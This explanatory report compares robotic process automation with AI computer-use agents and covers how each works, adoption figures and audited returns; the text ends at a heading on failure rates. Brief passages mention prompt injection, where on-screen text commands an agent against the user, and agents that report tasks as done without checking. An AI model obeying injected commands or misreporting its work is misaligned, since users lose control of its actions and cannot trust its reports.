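# Robotic process automation and general computer-use agents in practice: adoption, reliability and value

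## What are robotic process automation and computer-use agents?

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that carries out a fixed, pre-written sequence of actions in the interfaces of other programs. A computer-use agent is an AI model that looks at the screen, chooses the next click or keystroke, and repeats this until it judges the task done. Both do office work through a graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and forms that people use to operate a program. In RPA, a developer works out the steps in advance and stores them as a script, and each running copy of a script is called a bot. With an agent, someone states the goal in ordinary language and the model works out the steps during the job. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, for the 2027 proceedings of the machine-learning conference MLSys)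 puts the two on one continuum, from systems whose designers fix everything beforehand to systems that decide a great deal at run time.

A typical job for either is copying invoices from a spreadsheet into a company's accounting system. Each row of the spreadsheet lists one invoice's supplier, number, date and amount, and an accounts clerk has to type it into a web form and press Submit. Most rows need no thought, but a few do because the date is missing or the supplier isn't in the system. People in the trade call it "swivel-chair" work when a person takes structured data out of one program, applies some rules, and types it into another.

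### Why work through the screen at all

It is often better to move the invoices through an API, a channel through which one program sends commands or data to another without using the screen. If the accounting system has one, a short program can send it every invoice directly. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a calendar. An AI agent can book a meeting with a single API call, but to do it through the screen, it has to open the calendar, find the day, fill in the fields and click to save. The paper, by Microsoft researchers, argues that the API route is generally faster, more reliable and easier to secure.

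Automation that works through the screen can reach more software than automation that works through an API. An API offers only the functions that its developers chose to expose, and plenty of office software exposes few or none, but the screen is always available because people need it to use the program. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) describes a Brazilian breast specialist who needed patients' mammography and ultrasound reports from a laboratory's web portal. Nothing connected the portal to the platform that held the patients' records, so the doctor looked up each patient and saved each report by hand. The portal had no download button, and the reports had to be saved through the print function. *Build production agents with computer use*, a product announcement from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, quotes a customer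 whose agents work in healthcare and insurance systems "that have no API".

Organisations also use RPA because it works on top of their existing systems without changing them, an approach that *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025) calls "outside-in". Staff in the accounts department can draw a bot as a flowchart without waiting for an IT project. However, the bot depends on a display that its owner designed for people and can redesign at any time.

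### How a script enters an invoice

The developer first records the actions once or assembles them as blocks in a flowchart editor. For the invoices, the sequence is roughly to read a row, open the form, type the supplier's name, invoice number, date and amount into the matching fields, click Submit, copy the confirmation number back into the spreadsheet, and go to the next row.

Every step that touches the screen needs a way to find its target. A script could store the target's position, but UiPath's *About Selectors*, a manual page from one of the largest RPA vendors, calls that method unreliable. The usual answer is a selector: a stored description of the button or field, made of its own attributes and those of the elements that contain it, starting from the program's top window. In UiPath's notation, a selector for the amount field could look like this:

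`<html title='New invoice'/><webctrl tag='INPUT' id='amount'/>`

The first part identifies the browser page by its title, and the second identifies an input field by its internal name. The software usually writes the selector itself when the developer points at the field, but the developer has to make sure it relies on attributes that stay constant. Some web applications give their fields new internal names each time they start, so a selector that uses one of those names won't find the field after a restart.

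The developer has to write the rules for each branch before the run. For example, if the amount exceeds 10,000, the automation ticks the box for a second approval, and if the currency is dollars, it uses a different form. A case that the automation was not built to handle is called an exception, and it must go to a person or another process.

In a larger operation, one process reads the spreadsheet rows and creates a queue item for each invoice, and a second enters the items one at a time. UiPath uses invoices as its own example of this arrangement. The queue keeps each item's status, number of retries and history, so a failure on one invoice is recorded and need not stop the others. Schulz and colleagues built a similar system for the doctor's reports. Their robot read a control table, put the patients with missing reports into a queue, logged in to the portal once, worked through the names,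 and updated the table at the end.

UiPath separates failed items, such as invoices, by why they failed. An application exception is a technical fault, such as when the accounting system freezes and the bot cannot find the amount field. Trying again may well work, so the system can do so automatically. A business exception is a fault in the data, such as an invoice without a date. A retry would fail in the same way, so it makes sense to notify someone instead. ServiceNow, another vendor, describes the same rule in *Using auto-retry functionality for your failed work items in RPA Hub*. A manager can assign the failed items to a reviewer, who decides what to do with each.

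These mechanisms catch only the errors that trigger a warning. Suppose the spreadsheet has 1,500 where the supplier billed 15,000. The form accepts the number, the bot logs a success, and nobody checks the entry. This is a silent error, meaning a wrong result that looks correct and triggers no warning when it occurs.

According to UiPath's *Attended Vs Unattended Robots*, an attended bot runs on the worker's own computer and starts when the worker, or an event such as an incoming phone call, triggers it. An unattended bot usually runs on a dedicated machine, and a central scheduler starts it. UiPath's *Automation Scenarios Attended vs Unattended Automation* explains that an unattended bot also has its own login credentials, whereas an attended bot uses the worker's. In the attended version of the invoice job, the clerk opens a row, presses a key, watches the bot fill in the form, glances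 over it and clicks Submit. In the unattended version, the bot processes four hundred invoices at two in the morning, and the clerk finds the exceptions in the queue at nine. Nobody looks at each form before it is submitted, so the clerk has to rely on the logs and the queue to find errors.

### How an agent enters an invoice

To use an agent, someone writes an instruction instead of recording steps or writing selectors. The instruction might be "Enter each row of this spreadsheet into the new-invoice form, and ask me if a supplier is not on the list." Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, describes what happens next.

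1. A program on the user's side sends the model the instruction, together with the actions it may request. Anthropic's current version has 17, among them taking a screenshot, clicking, typing, scrolling, pressing a key and waiting.
2. The model typically begins by requesting a screenshot. The program takes one and sends back the image.
3. The model replies with an action, for example a left click at the point 512, 742, counted in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot.
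4. The program performs the click and returns the outcome, usually along with a new screenshot.
5. The cycle repeats until the model answers in plain text without requesting any action, or until it hits a limit on the number of rounds. Developers set that limit so that a confused agent cannot run up charges forever.

The model itself never touches the computer. It emits requests, and ordinary software carries them out.

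*ScaleCUA* (2025), a paper on open-source agents, condenses the loop into two equations:

*a*ₜ = π(*task*, *o*ₜ, *h*₍<ₜ₎) and *o*ₜ₊₁ = *E*(*a*ₜ)

Here *a*ₜ is the action at step *t*, π is the model, *o*ₜ is what the model currently observes, and *h* is the history of earlier actions and observations. *E* is the computer, which turns the action into a new observation. Every action an agent takes depends on the screen, whereas a script's action at step *t* is whatever the developer wrote on line *t* and depends on the screen only where the developer added a check.

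The decision to stop is a weak point because it depends on the model's own judgment of the situation. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and advises developers to tell it to take a screenshot after each step and assess the result. An agent that skips this check could report that it had entered forty invoices when the form had rejected one. An agent can also stop to ask for help. The model in OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) hands control to the user for login details and CAPTCHAs.

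Newer versions request several actions at once, such as clicking the amount field, typing the amount and taking a screenshot. This saves time because each round trip to the model is slow, but the agent does not see the screen between the click and the typing. Anthropic tells developers to stop the sequence at the first action that fails. However, a click that lands in the wrong field does not count as a failure, so the typing goes ahead and the agent can't notice the mistake until it receives the final screenshot.

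The most general input for a computer-use agent is the screen's pixels, which are available for any program with a display. However, the agent sees them only as a series of still images. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* compares this view to a flipbook and notes that the model can miss things that appear only briefly, such as a "Saved" message that fades after a second. Small print can also become unreadable when the software shrinks a screenshot to fit the model's limits, which is why Claude can ask to zoom in on a region.

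On web pages, an agent can often also read the accessibility tree, a structured list of page elements that browsers produce for screen readers and similar aids. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, each element comes with its type, name and a reference number, such as textbox "Amount", reference 3. The model can then request a click on reference 3 without giving coordinates. The reference still works if the layout shifts, and reading the tree often costs less than reading a screenshot. Some content, such as a remote-desktop window inside the page, never appears in the tree in a useful form, so the agent uses screenshots instead. A third source is the page's underlying code. OpenAI's *Computer use* guide describes a set-up where the model writes and runs short programs that act on the code directly, and switches to working visually when necessary.

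A reference number serves much the same purpose as the selector a developer writes into a script, but the selector stays there for months. The reference lasts only until the browser tab moves to another page or the page's structure changes substantially, after which the agent has to read the page again.

**Why two runs can differ.** A script given the same data and the same screens takes the same steps. A language model normally draws each output from a range of likely ones, so the same screenshot can lead to a different click, which leads to a different screen, and the two runs diverge from there. When OpenAI launched its agent in January 2025, it published repeated trials of single prompts. The agent put a shopping list into a to-do application in 10 out of 10 attempts, but found a suitable house on a property site in only 3 out of 10. Wording also affected the results. A search for a concert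 hall succeeded 3 times in 10, and 8 times in 10 once the prompt gave the hours more exactly and suggested checking the site's filters. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these rates are out of date, but agents' results still vary. Schulz and colleagues ran a script and an agent twice on the same patients, a week apart, and the agent's results changed more between rounds than the script's, though their agent used a small and fairly old model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite.

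### When the form changes

An interface change is any alteration to a program's screens that can break an automation built for the earlier version. If the Submit button moves from the bottom of an invoice form to the top, a script that stores screen positions will click on empty space or on whatever replaced the button. A script that uses selectors will usually still work, because the button's attributes haven't changed. It will fail if the redesign also moved the button into a different panel and the selector refers to the old panel. A computer-use agent finds the button in its next screenshot.

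A renamed field is trickier. Suppose "Amount" becomes "Total including tax". If the bot's selector relies on the visible label, the bot can't find the field, and every invoice goes to the exception queue until a developer updates the script. That failure is annoying but easy to notice. If the selector relies on an internal name that did not change, the bot keeps typing amounts without tax into a field that now expects them with tax, and nothing flags the errors. An agent reads the new label and has to interpret it. It may add the tax, ask the user, or type the old figure. Unlike the script, it could get this right, but its mistakes may not show up in the queue either.

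An unexpected dialog, such as "This supplier has an open credit note. Continue?", blocks a scripted bot unless the developer foresaw it. The bot's next step cannot reach the field underneath, the retry will probably hit the same dialog, and a person has to sort it out. An agent sees the dialog and picks a button. The right choice depends on the company's policy on credit notes, which the agent has only if someone included it in the instructions. In early 2025, Zhang and colleagues listed unfamiliar pop-ups, shifted layouts and renamed elements among the things that break agents too. Agents are also exposed to prompt injection, an attack that uses on-screen text to give them commands. Anthropic warns that Claude will in some circumstances follow commands it finds on a page even when they conflict with the user's. Scripted bots do not share this risk because they do not interpret the text they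 meet.

### From screen scraping to Operator

RPA developed from screen scrapers, which recorded a user's exact mouse movements and played them back, and from macros, which bundle several actions into one. Programmers had their own tools, such as Selenium for web browsers and AutoHotkey for Windows. Blue Prism, Automation Anywhere and UiPath, all founded in the 2000s, turned the idea into a product for large organisations. Their software identified fields and buttons as logical elements, where the scrapers had used screen coordinates. It also added the queues, schedulers and logs that finance departments require before letting a program work on their accounts. But it kept the weaknesses of the earlier tools. *CUAAudit* (2026) describes hand-built GUI automation as brittle when interfaces changed, laborious to maintain, and unable to carry over from one application to another.

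Agents became possible when language models learned to take in images. *UFO2* (2025) credits early research systems such as its predecessor, UFO, with showing that one such model, GPT-4V, could turn a plain-language request into a series of GUI actions without a hand-written script. Anthropic released the first widely noticed product, computer use, as a public beta on 22 October 2024, and announced it in *Introducing computer use* (2024), a post that also presented two new Claude models. Anthropic had trained the model on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and its researchers were surprised at how quickly the skill carried over to other software. Much of the work went into teaching the model to count pixels accurately so that it could click in the right place. The company acknowledged that the result was slow and often wrong. During filming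 of the launch demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped one recording, and in another it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, a web agent for US subscribers to its Pro plan, and later folded it into ChatGPT. Both companies' first models worked from screenshots and coordinates, and both scored far below people on tests of general computer use. In 2026 Anthropic took computer use out of beta and added the browser tool. This tool gives the model the screenshot along with the page structure, which RPA developers had been writing selectors against for years.

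## How many organisations use robotic process automation?

Published figures for RPA adoption run from 3% to 95% of organisations, mainly because they measure different things. Market researchers add up what customers pay for the software. European statistical offices ask only about automation that involves AI. Consultants and vendors survey executives, and their highest figures include companies that are merely trying RPA out.

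### Spending on RPA software

The research company Gartner estimates vendors' annual revenue from RPA. Its definition covers only scripts that work through the screen, according to PEX Network's *Gartner releases Magic Quadrant for robotic process automation (RPA)*, so the totals leave out other kinds of office automation. Gartner (2019) estimated the market at $846 million in 2018 and forecast $1.3 billion for 2019. The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from Gartner's *Market Share Analysis* (2024), and the 2024 figure comes from a UiPath press release quoting Gartner.

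| Year | RPA software revenue | Growth on previous year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | $519 million | |
| 2018 | $846 million | 63% |
| 2019 (forecast) | $1.3 billion | about 54% |
| 2022 | $2.6 billion | about 22% |
| 2023 | $3.2 billion | 22% |
| 2024 | $3.8 billion | 18% |

Revenue grew about four and a half times between 2018 and 2024. Growth has slowed a lot, but in 2024 it was still well above the 10.7% for infrastructure software as a whole. Gartner warned that AI had brought alternatives to conventional RPA.

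Other research companies publish much bigger figures. PEX Network also cites a forecast by The Research Insights of $46.66 billion by 2034, with growth of 23.13% a year. That rate implies about $5.8 billion for 2024, about 50% more than Gartner's total for the same year. The two companies are probably including different products, so comparing a figure from one with a later figure from the other would not measure growth.

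In 2018, North America accounted for 51% of the revenue and Western Europe for 23%. Gartner found RPA in every industry but named banks, insurers, telecoms companies and utilities as the biggest adopters. These organisations tend to have many old systems that don't connect to each other, and Gartner thought the main reason for buying RPA was the need to link them.

Revenue is a poor guide to the number of users. It excludes companies that build their bots with free tools such as Selenium, and includes as much from a company that buys a licence and never gets a bot working as from one that uses it every night. Microsoft, SAP, Salesforce and IBM now all sell RPA alongside a great deal of other software, which makes it harder to tell which customers meant to buy RPA. Revenue can also rise for years without any new organisation adopting RPA, if existing customers keep buying more.

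### UiPath's customers

That last possibility is close to what happened at UiPath, which had the largest market share in 2018, at 13.6%. In the year to January 2026, its revenue rose 13% to $1.611 billion, or 11% excluding exchange-rate changes. Over the same year, its number of customers went from about 10,753 to about 10,747, according to UiPath's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators.

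UiPath counts a customer as an account with an active licence or subscription, whether sold directly or through a partner. It counts a company with many divisions once and excludes people on free or trial versions. Free use could therefore have grown, or bots could have spread from one department of a bank to another, without raising the total. But the flat total suggests that few additional organisations are paying.

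UiPath's customer mix shifted toward larger spenders. In the company's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Ashim Gupta told analysts that the vast majority of the customers it lost were small spenders. The number paying more than $30,000 a year grew by 7%. By January 2026, 2,565 customers were paying at least $100,000 a year, including 357 paying at least $1 million. About three quarters of customers were paying less than $100,000.

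Growth has continued since. *UiPath ARR to pass $2B as AI needs ‘exactness, governance, and trust’* (Dina, 2026) reports the results that UiPath announced on 3 December 2026. Revenue for the quarter to the end of October was $461 million, up 12% from $411 million a year earlier (UiPath, 2025). Annualised recurring revenue, roughly what current contracts bring in over a year, also rose 12%, from $1.782 billion to $1.998 billion. Customers from a year earlier were spending 8% more in total, after subtracting those who left, so about two thirds of the growth came from organisations that already had the software.

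Not all of this money is for RPA. UiPath also sells software testing, document processing and AI agents, and by January 2026 its AI products accounted for nearly $200 million of its $1.853 billion in recurring revenue. Daniel Dines, UiPath's founder and chief executive, told analysts that the company was not seeing agents replace scripted unattended bots in production and that the scripted business was still growing. His company sells both, and he has an interest in saying so. UiPath's total revenue is consistent with his account but isn't enough to confirm it.

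UiPath's revenue in the year to January 2025 was about $1.43 billion, or three eighths of Gartner's $3.8 billion figure for the whole RPA market in 2024. If other vendors' customers spend as much on average as UiPath's do, there are roughly 29,000 RPA customers worldwide. The real number of organisations could easily be a few times higher, because part of UiPath's revenue comes from other products and its competitors may have smaller customers. It could also be lower, because some organisations buy from two vendors and are counted twice. Even 100,000 would be a small fraction of the world's businesses with ten or more staff, which number in the millions.

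### Official statistics

Statistical offices have a big advantage over vendors because they sample from the whole population of businesses, including those with no interest in automation. But the European offices ask about RPA only as a kind of AI.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, lists seven kinds of AI in its survey of businesses with at least ten staff. One is "technologies automating different workflows or assisting in decision making", followed in brackets by "AI-based software robotic process automation", according to EU Reporter's *Usage of AI technologies increasing in EU enterprises*.

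Read literally, this question excludes the most ordinary form of RPA. A company whose bot copies invoices into a form by fixed rules should answer no, because the script uses no AI. A company should answer yes if its software only recommends which loan applications to approve, although that software may never operate another program's screen. Some managers will surely see the words "robotic process automation" and tick the box for a plain script anyway, and nobody knows how many. The AI supplement to the US Census Bureau's business survey also classes RPA as AI, so it has the same problem with plain scripts.

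At most 4.8% of EU businesses with ten or more staff used AI-based RPA in 2024, because it was not among the three most common kinds of AI, which were text analysis (6.9%), language generation (5.4%) and speech recognition (4.8%). Overall, 13.5% of these businesses used some form of AI. For businesses with at least 250 staff, the upper limit on AI-based RPA is much looser, because 42% of them used some form of AI, according to Dell'Anna and Yilmaz in *AI on the rise among European businesses*.

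Spain's national statistics institute, INE, publishes a finer breakdown. Its figure of 37.16% for enterprises using AI for "workflow automation or decision-making support" must be a share of those that use AI, because only 9.55% of all enterprises use any. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 3.5% of all enterprises.

| Staff | Use any AI | Share of AI users with workflow automation or decision support | Share of all enterprises |
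| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 to 49 | 6.6% | 30.8% | 2.0% |
| 50 to 249 | 19.8% | 41.1% | 8.1% |
| 250 or more | 40.6% | 55.8% | 22.7% |
| All with 10 or more | 9.6% | 37.2% | 3.5% |

A large Spanish enterprise is about eleven times as likely as a small one to use this kind of software. Large organisations have more clerks doing the same task, so one script saves more work, and they are more likely to have developers who can maintain it. The shares have probably risen since INE collected the data. Dell'Anna and Yilmaz put AI use among large Spanish companies at 44% in 2024, slightly above the 40.6% in INE's table, and AI use was rising quickly across Europe at the time.

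Eurostat's sample and INE's totals also exclude the financial sector, although Gartner named banking and insurance among the industries that use RPA most. Eurostat's sample leaves out public administration and health care too. UiPath lists customers in all of these fields. A survey that included them would almost certainly find more RPA, particularly among large organisations.

### Why surveys of executives give such different answers

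Surveys specifically about RPA avoid the AI problem but have worse ones. FutureCFO's *This firm says the majority of execs surveyed have adopted RPA* (2019) reports that 95% of the 450 executives surveyed by the consulting firm Protiviti, in several regions and industries, said they "use or are experimenting with" RPA. In a survey by the RPA vendor Softomotive, reported by Verdict, 46% of medium-sized US businesses had implemented RPA or were using it at scale in several parts of the organisation.

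The consulting firm Deloitte found a far smaller number because it measured scale. Its *Robotic process automation (RPA) trends and to-do list for scaling* surveyed more than 400 executives in 2017, and only 3% had more than 50 robots in service, Deloitte's threshold for having reached any form of scale.

Much of the gap comes from the surveys' wording. A company with one bot on trial in its accounts department would count towards Protiviti's 95%, because it is experimenting. Softomotive would probably count it among the half of businesses that had implemented RPA on a small scale or were looking into it. Deloitte would leave it out of the 3%. All three results could accurately describe the same set of companies, but none measures how many had a bot doing routine work every day, which is what most people mean by "using" RPA.

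Deloitte's threshold of 50 robots is also much harder for a small organisation to reach. The Brazilian doctor who used a robot to fetch mammography reports did not need 50. A company with 60 staff could automate everything worth automating with two or three robots and still count as not having scaled. The 3% is therefore best read as the share of organisations that had a large RPA operation in 2017, when the market was about a seventh of its 2024 size. The share must be higher now, given that 357 customers pay UiPath alone at least $1 million a year.

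Wording explains only part of the difference between the surveys. Softomotive's two groups add up to 96%, so only about 4% of its medium-sized businesses were neither using RPA nor looking into it, which is very hard to believe of medium-sized businesses in general. In INE's table, 8% of Spanish enterprises with 50 to 249 staff had AI-based workflow automation or decision support, and plain scripts would have to be extraordinarily common among the rest to close the gap. More likely, people with no interest in RPA don't fill in questionnaires about it. The same effect seems to lie behind Protiviti's 95%.

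Deloitte's sample also leaned towards RPA, since its respondents ran finance, procurement, HR and shared service centres, the departments with the most repetitive data entry. A random sample of organisations would presumably have produced a figure even lower than 3%.

All three sponsors had something to sell. A vendor benefits if hesitant buyers believe that everyone else already has the product. Deloitte's low figure was also consistent with its commercial interests, because it appeared in a guide to scaling up RPA, which Deloitte advises clients on. This doesn't mean that anyone made up the numbers, but the sponsors chose whom to survey and how to define adoption.

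The surveys were more useful for showing what existing users planned to do. In Protiviti's survey, 61% of adopters expected to expand their use within two years. In Deloitte's, 78% of organisations that had already implemented RPA expected to invest more over the next three years. Gartner's revenue series suggests that they largely did. The surveys could not show how far RPA would spread to organisations that had none, and UiPath's flat customer count casts doubt on whether it is spreading quickly now.

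### The likely range

For businesses with 10 to 49 staff, the best-supported estimate is that 2% to 5% use RPA. The lower figure is the Spanish share for AI-based tools in INE's survey. The upper figure allows for plain scripts and for growth since that survey, and it is consistent with the modest number of paying customers worldwide. The range could be too low if many small businesses use free tools, but an estimate near Softomotive's 46% would need much better evidence than a vendor's survey.

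For businesses with 250 or more staff in Europe and North America, the range is much wider, at roughly 20% to 50%. The estimate again starts from the Spanish figure of 23%. That figure is not a strict minimum, because it includes some enterprises that have only decision-support software. But it also excludes plain scripts and the whole financial sector, and those omissions probably have a larger effect. The upper end is a judgement, because no representative survey here covers ordinary RPA in large companies. Among big banks and insurers, the share may well be above 50%. The worldwide share for large businesses is probably lower than in these two regions, which accounted for about three quarters of RPA spending in 2018.

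Even an accurate count of organisations wouldn't show how much work their bots do. In March 2026 Dines described a US semiconductor company that runs more than 3,000 automations on UiPath's software. That company and the doctor with one robot would each count as one user. Executives who had implemented RPA told Deloitte that robots could provide, on average, an estimated 20% of their operation's capacity, but Deloitte did not measure how much work the robots were doing. The adoption figures also don't distinguish companies whose bots have run for years from those about to switch off their only bot.

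## What has robotic process automation delivered, and why do programmes stall?

Some RPA programmes have taken over hundreds of thousands of transactions a month and paid for themselves within a year. Others have spent six-figure sums on bots that nobody used. Most of the detailed evidence comes from case studies of successful companies or from audits of US government agencies, which fell far short of their own forecasts. Neither source represents the typical programme, but the audits are especially useful because someone other than the programme's manager checked the numbers.

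### Two companies where it worked

The best-known success is O2, a British mobile phone company. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) describes how it automated 15 back-office processes, such as checking customers' credit and moving their numbers to new SIM cards. By April 2015 O2 had more than 160 robots, each one a licence for Blue Prism's software. They handled 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month, about 35% of the back office's total. O2 put the payback period at 12 months and the three-year return on investment at 650% to 800%. A later journal article on the same case, *Robotic Process Automation at Telefonica O2* (Lacity and Willcocks, 2016), gives annual returns of up to 200%, slightly lower than the three-year figure implies.

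The 2015 paper does not break down the costs and savings behind those percentages, but it has enough detail for a rough check of the staff savings. O2's Indian outsourcing company had about 250 people on back-office work that would have needed nearly 500 without the robots. If the robots replaced 250 people, each of those people would have handled about 1,800 transactions a month, or about one every five minutes. O2 mostly automated tasks that take a few minutes, so the claim is plausible.

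Some of O2's improvement came before the software rollout, when it cut its back-office headcount by 10% by simplifying processes and dropping pointless ones. For example, staff were still checking that hundreds of thousands of orders had shipped, although the order process had become 99.99% accurate.

Xchanging, an outsourcing company that processed paperwork for the London insurance market, made smaller savings. *Robotic Process Automation at Xchanging* (Willcocks, Lacity and Craig, 2015) reports that the company had automated 14 processes with 27 robots by June 2015. A manager put the volume at about 70,000 cases a month. Costs fell by 11% to 30%, depending on the process. One robot, which staff named Poppy, created the notes that brokers use to submit premiums. A batch of 500 had taken people days and took the robot about half an hour.

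Poppy was fast but saved 30% at most, because people still had to put the brokers' data into a standard template before it could start and deal with the cases it couldn't complete. In another process, the number of staff needed to administer electronic policies fell from seven to two. Xchanging removed waste from that process at the same time, so not all of the reduction came from automation.

Blue Prism sponsored the research on both companies, which were its customers, and most of the figures came from the managers who ran the programmes. The two cases are good evidence of what RPA can do in favourable conditions, but not of what a typical buyer gets. In an interview for Outsourcing Journal's *The IT Function and RPA*, Willcocks said that 13 case studies had found considerable benefits but that take-up had been surprisingly slow.

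### What auditors found in US agencies

*The State of Federal RPA* (2021), published by the Federal RPA Community of Practice, a network of officials who promote the technology, counted about 1,000 automations across the US government. It credited them with creating 1,499,105 hours of annual "capacity", equivalent to about 750 full-time employees at 2,000 hours each. Agencies reported these figures themselves in a voluntary survey. Of the 49 programmes, 26 reported less than 5,000 hours each, which is less than the work of two and a half full-time employees.

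The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles federal buildings and purchasing, had one of the larger programmes. It stated in its 2020 financial report that more than 70 bots were freeing over 240,000 hours a year. Its programme manager told GovernmentCIO Media & Research that the average automation freed about 3,400 hours, against a goal of 2,000. But in November 2023, GSA's inspector general concluded that the agency lacked evidence for its savings, though they may have been real. The auditors told GSA to measure hours in a way that others could check, and to track what each bot cost. The inspector general accepted in its *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026) that GSA had done so, but gave no new savings total.

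The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) fared much worse. Its IT office reported 14 bots in use, saving 13,644 hours a year. *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (HUD Office of Inspector General, 2023) found seven in use, saving 1,015 hours a year, about half of one full-time job. The IT office had relied on estimates that other departments made before the bots existed, whereas the inspectors asked the people who used the bots.

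Two bots accounted for more than four fifths of the total hours HUD claimed to save. One was supposed to save 9,100 hours by summarising financial reports for an audit, but it took about three years to build, and by then staff had done the work by hand. The other emailed a survey to grant recipients. HUD cut back that bot's functions during development, and its expected saving fell from 2,100 hours to 24. HUD had earlier publicly claimed that a bot, apparently the same one, cut one step from 40 hours to 30 seconds.

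HUD also spent at least $489,885 on a bot to remind staff to take their security training. It expected the bot to save 100 hours a year but never put it into use. Another bot cost at least $408,238 and would save 316 hours a year. Over five years, this second bot would cost roughly $250 per hour saved, about twice what the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) assumes an hour of a senior contracting officer's time is worth.

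The IRS had a more useful bot, which gathered data from several websites to check whether a vendor was fit to receive a federal contract. TIGTA's *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, matched the bot's usage records to contracts by vendor number and found that it covered 1,096 contracts in its first year. At the IRS's estimate of 2.5 hours per check, that is 2,740 hours, worth $328,800 at $120 an hour. The contractor who built the bot charged $376,450, so recovering that fee would take about 14 months, not counting the IRS's own costs.

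The IRS had expected to save 11,250 hours a year. It trained all 224 contracting staff to use the bot, but fell short partly because it did not require them to use it, for fear of hurting morale. The forecast was also too high. The audit found only 2,774 new contracts, and using the bot on every one would have saved about 6,900 hours.

| Programme | Hours a year claimed or forecast | Hours auditors could support |
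| --- | --- | --- |
| GSA, over 70 bots | over 240,000 | no supported total |
| HUD, 14 reported bots | 13,644 | 1,015 (7%) |
| IRS, one bot | 11,250 | 2,740 (24%) |

These are three agencies out of dozens, and auditors may well choose programmes that look troubled. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust any total made by adding up forecasts.

### Why hours saved are not money saved

Companies usually calculate hours saved by multiplying the number of bot runs by the time a person would have taken for each, which is often a guess. The calculation can also leave out the hours people spend on exceptions and repairs, and include work that nobody would have done by hand. O2 had unusually good data because its outsourcing company's system had recorded for years how long each process took.

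Even when the hours saved are measured accurately, they save money only if the organisation then pays for less labour. If a bot saves 40 clerks an hour a week each, the total equals one full-time job, but the payroll stays the same because all 40 clerks still work there. *Get ready for robots* (2016), a paper by the accounting and consulting firm EY, warns that staff "drift off" to other work unless the company reorganises. Management then sees no savings and may refuse to fund the next phase.

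O2 avoided this problem because it paid its outsourcing company largely by the hour, so less work meant a smaller bill. Xchanging did not expect to make anyone redundant and moved people to other jobs. The IRS's $328,800 was the estimated value of staff time, and the audit did not show that spending fell by that amount. Freed time can still be valuable. The IRS's head of procurement wanted his staff to spend it negotiating with vendors, which might save far more than the bot does. But those gains are harder to measure and won't satisfy a finance director who expected a lower wage bill.

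The 2017 survey behind Deloitte's *The robots are ready. Are you?* hints at the same gap. RPA met or exceeded productivity expectations for 86% of respondents, but cost-reduction expectations for only 61%. Only 32 people answered these questions, so the gap is about eight people.

### How a programme stalls

**Programmes automate the best processes first.** O2 had about 60 core processes, made up of some 400 smaller ones. It automated a process only if that would save the work of at least three full-time staff, and many needed less than half of one person's time. The 15 it chose accounted for over a third of all transactions. O2 thought robots could eventually handle 700,000 transactions a month or more, so it hadn't run out of candidates by 2015. But as a programme moves on to smaller processes, each new bot tends to save less. The cost of building it doesn't fall as fast, because a developer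 still has to learn the process, write the rules, arrange access and test the result, however many cases the bot handles.

**Each process needs more rules than people expect.** A clerk knows that "St. Louis" and "Saint Louis" are the same place, but a script treats them as different unless someone writes a rule. When O2 took advance orders for the iPhone, some excited customers ordered it several times. A person would probably have realised each customer wanted one phone, but the robot shipped them all. Every order was valid, so this was a silent error, and O2 had to add "common sense" rules afterwards.

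EY estimated that a skilled team could automate a simple process in two to four weeks, but that the same job could take 10 to 15 weeks if the team followed heavy software procedures, lacked training and tried to automate too much. A business user can build a demonstration after a day or two of training, but EY recommended at least two weeks of classes and two to three months of supervised work before anyone built bots for daily use. Many companies discovered the need for this training only after a successful pilot, when they had to rework the bot or start again.

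**Exceptions accumulate.** EY advised companies to automate the easiest 70% of a process at first, because automating the rest could double the delivery time. This is sensible, but it keeps people involved in every process. At Xchanging, robots completed 93% of cases, but at 70,000 cases a month, the other 7% would still leave about 4,900 for people to handle. Each additional process brings more exceptions, which tend to be the cases that take longest.

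**Maintaining old bots takes developers' time away from building new ones.** Each time an interface change breaks a selector, someone has to repair and retest the script. *InfraMind* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) states that scripts need substantial manual maintenance whenever interfaces change, but does not measure that maintenance. The case studies and audits don't report how often bots broke either.

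The most bots a team can keep running is its working days per year divided by the days of maintenance each bot needs per year. Suppose three developers have about 660 working days a year between them, and each bot breaks twice a year and takes two days to fix each time. Repairing 40 bots takes 160 days, which leaves about 500 days to build more. By the time the team has 165 bots, repairs take all 660 days and the programme stops growing. Hiring more developers raises the limit, but it is harder to justify when the remaining processes save less.

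HUD's programme stalled much sooner because it depended on contractors. HUD let their contract expire in March 2022, after a first year that cost about $1.2 million. Only two employees managed RPA, both alongside other duties, and HUD's staff lacked the capacity to build new bots or properly maintain existing ones. HUD kept paying for software licences but abandoned at least nine bots it had been planning or developing. It had also never stored the central logs that would have shown which bots were working, so the IT office didn't know that two were out of use.

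The machines that run the bots can also hold a programme back. O2's robots initially worked two to three times slower than people, partly because their servers were in Glasgow and the company's systems were in the south of England. Fixing this took about 16 weeks. Later, the machine that coordinated the robots failed when their number quadrupled. One office at HUD gave up on a finished bot because the employee running it couldn't use the machine for anything else at the same time.

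In the audits, the main causes of disappointing results were badly chosen processes, low use and weak management, and broken selectors barely feature. Maintenance may well be a bigger problem in large programmes that have run for many years, but that claim rests mostly on assertion. Deloitte gave similarly broad reasons why many companies were "stuck" in 2017: IT problems, complicated processes, unrealistic expectations and a habit of treating RPA as an experiment.

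### Where the 30 to 50% failure rate comes from

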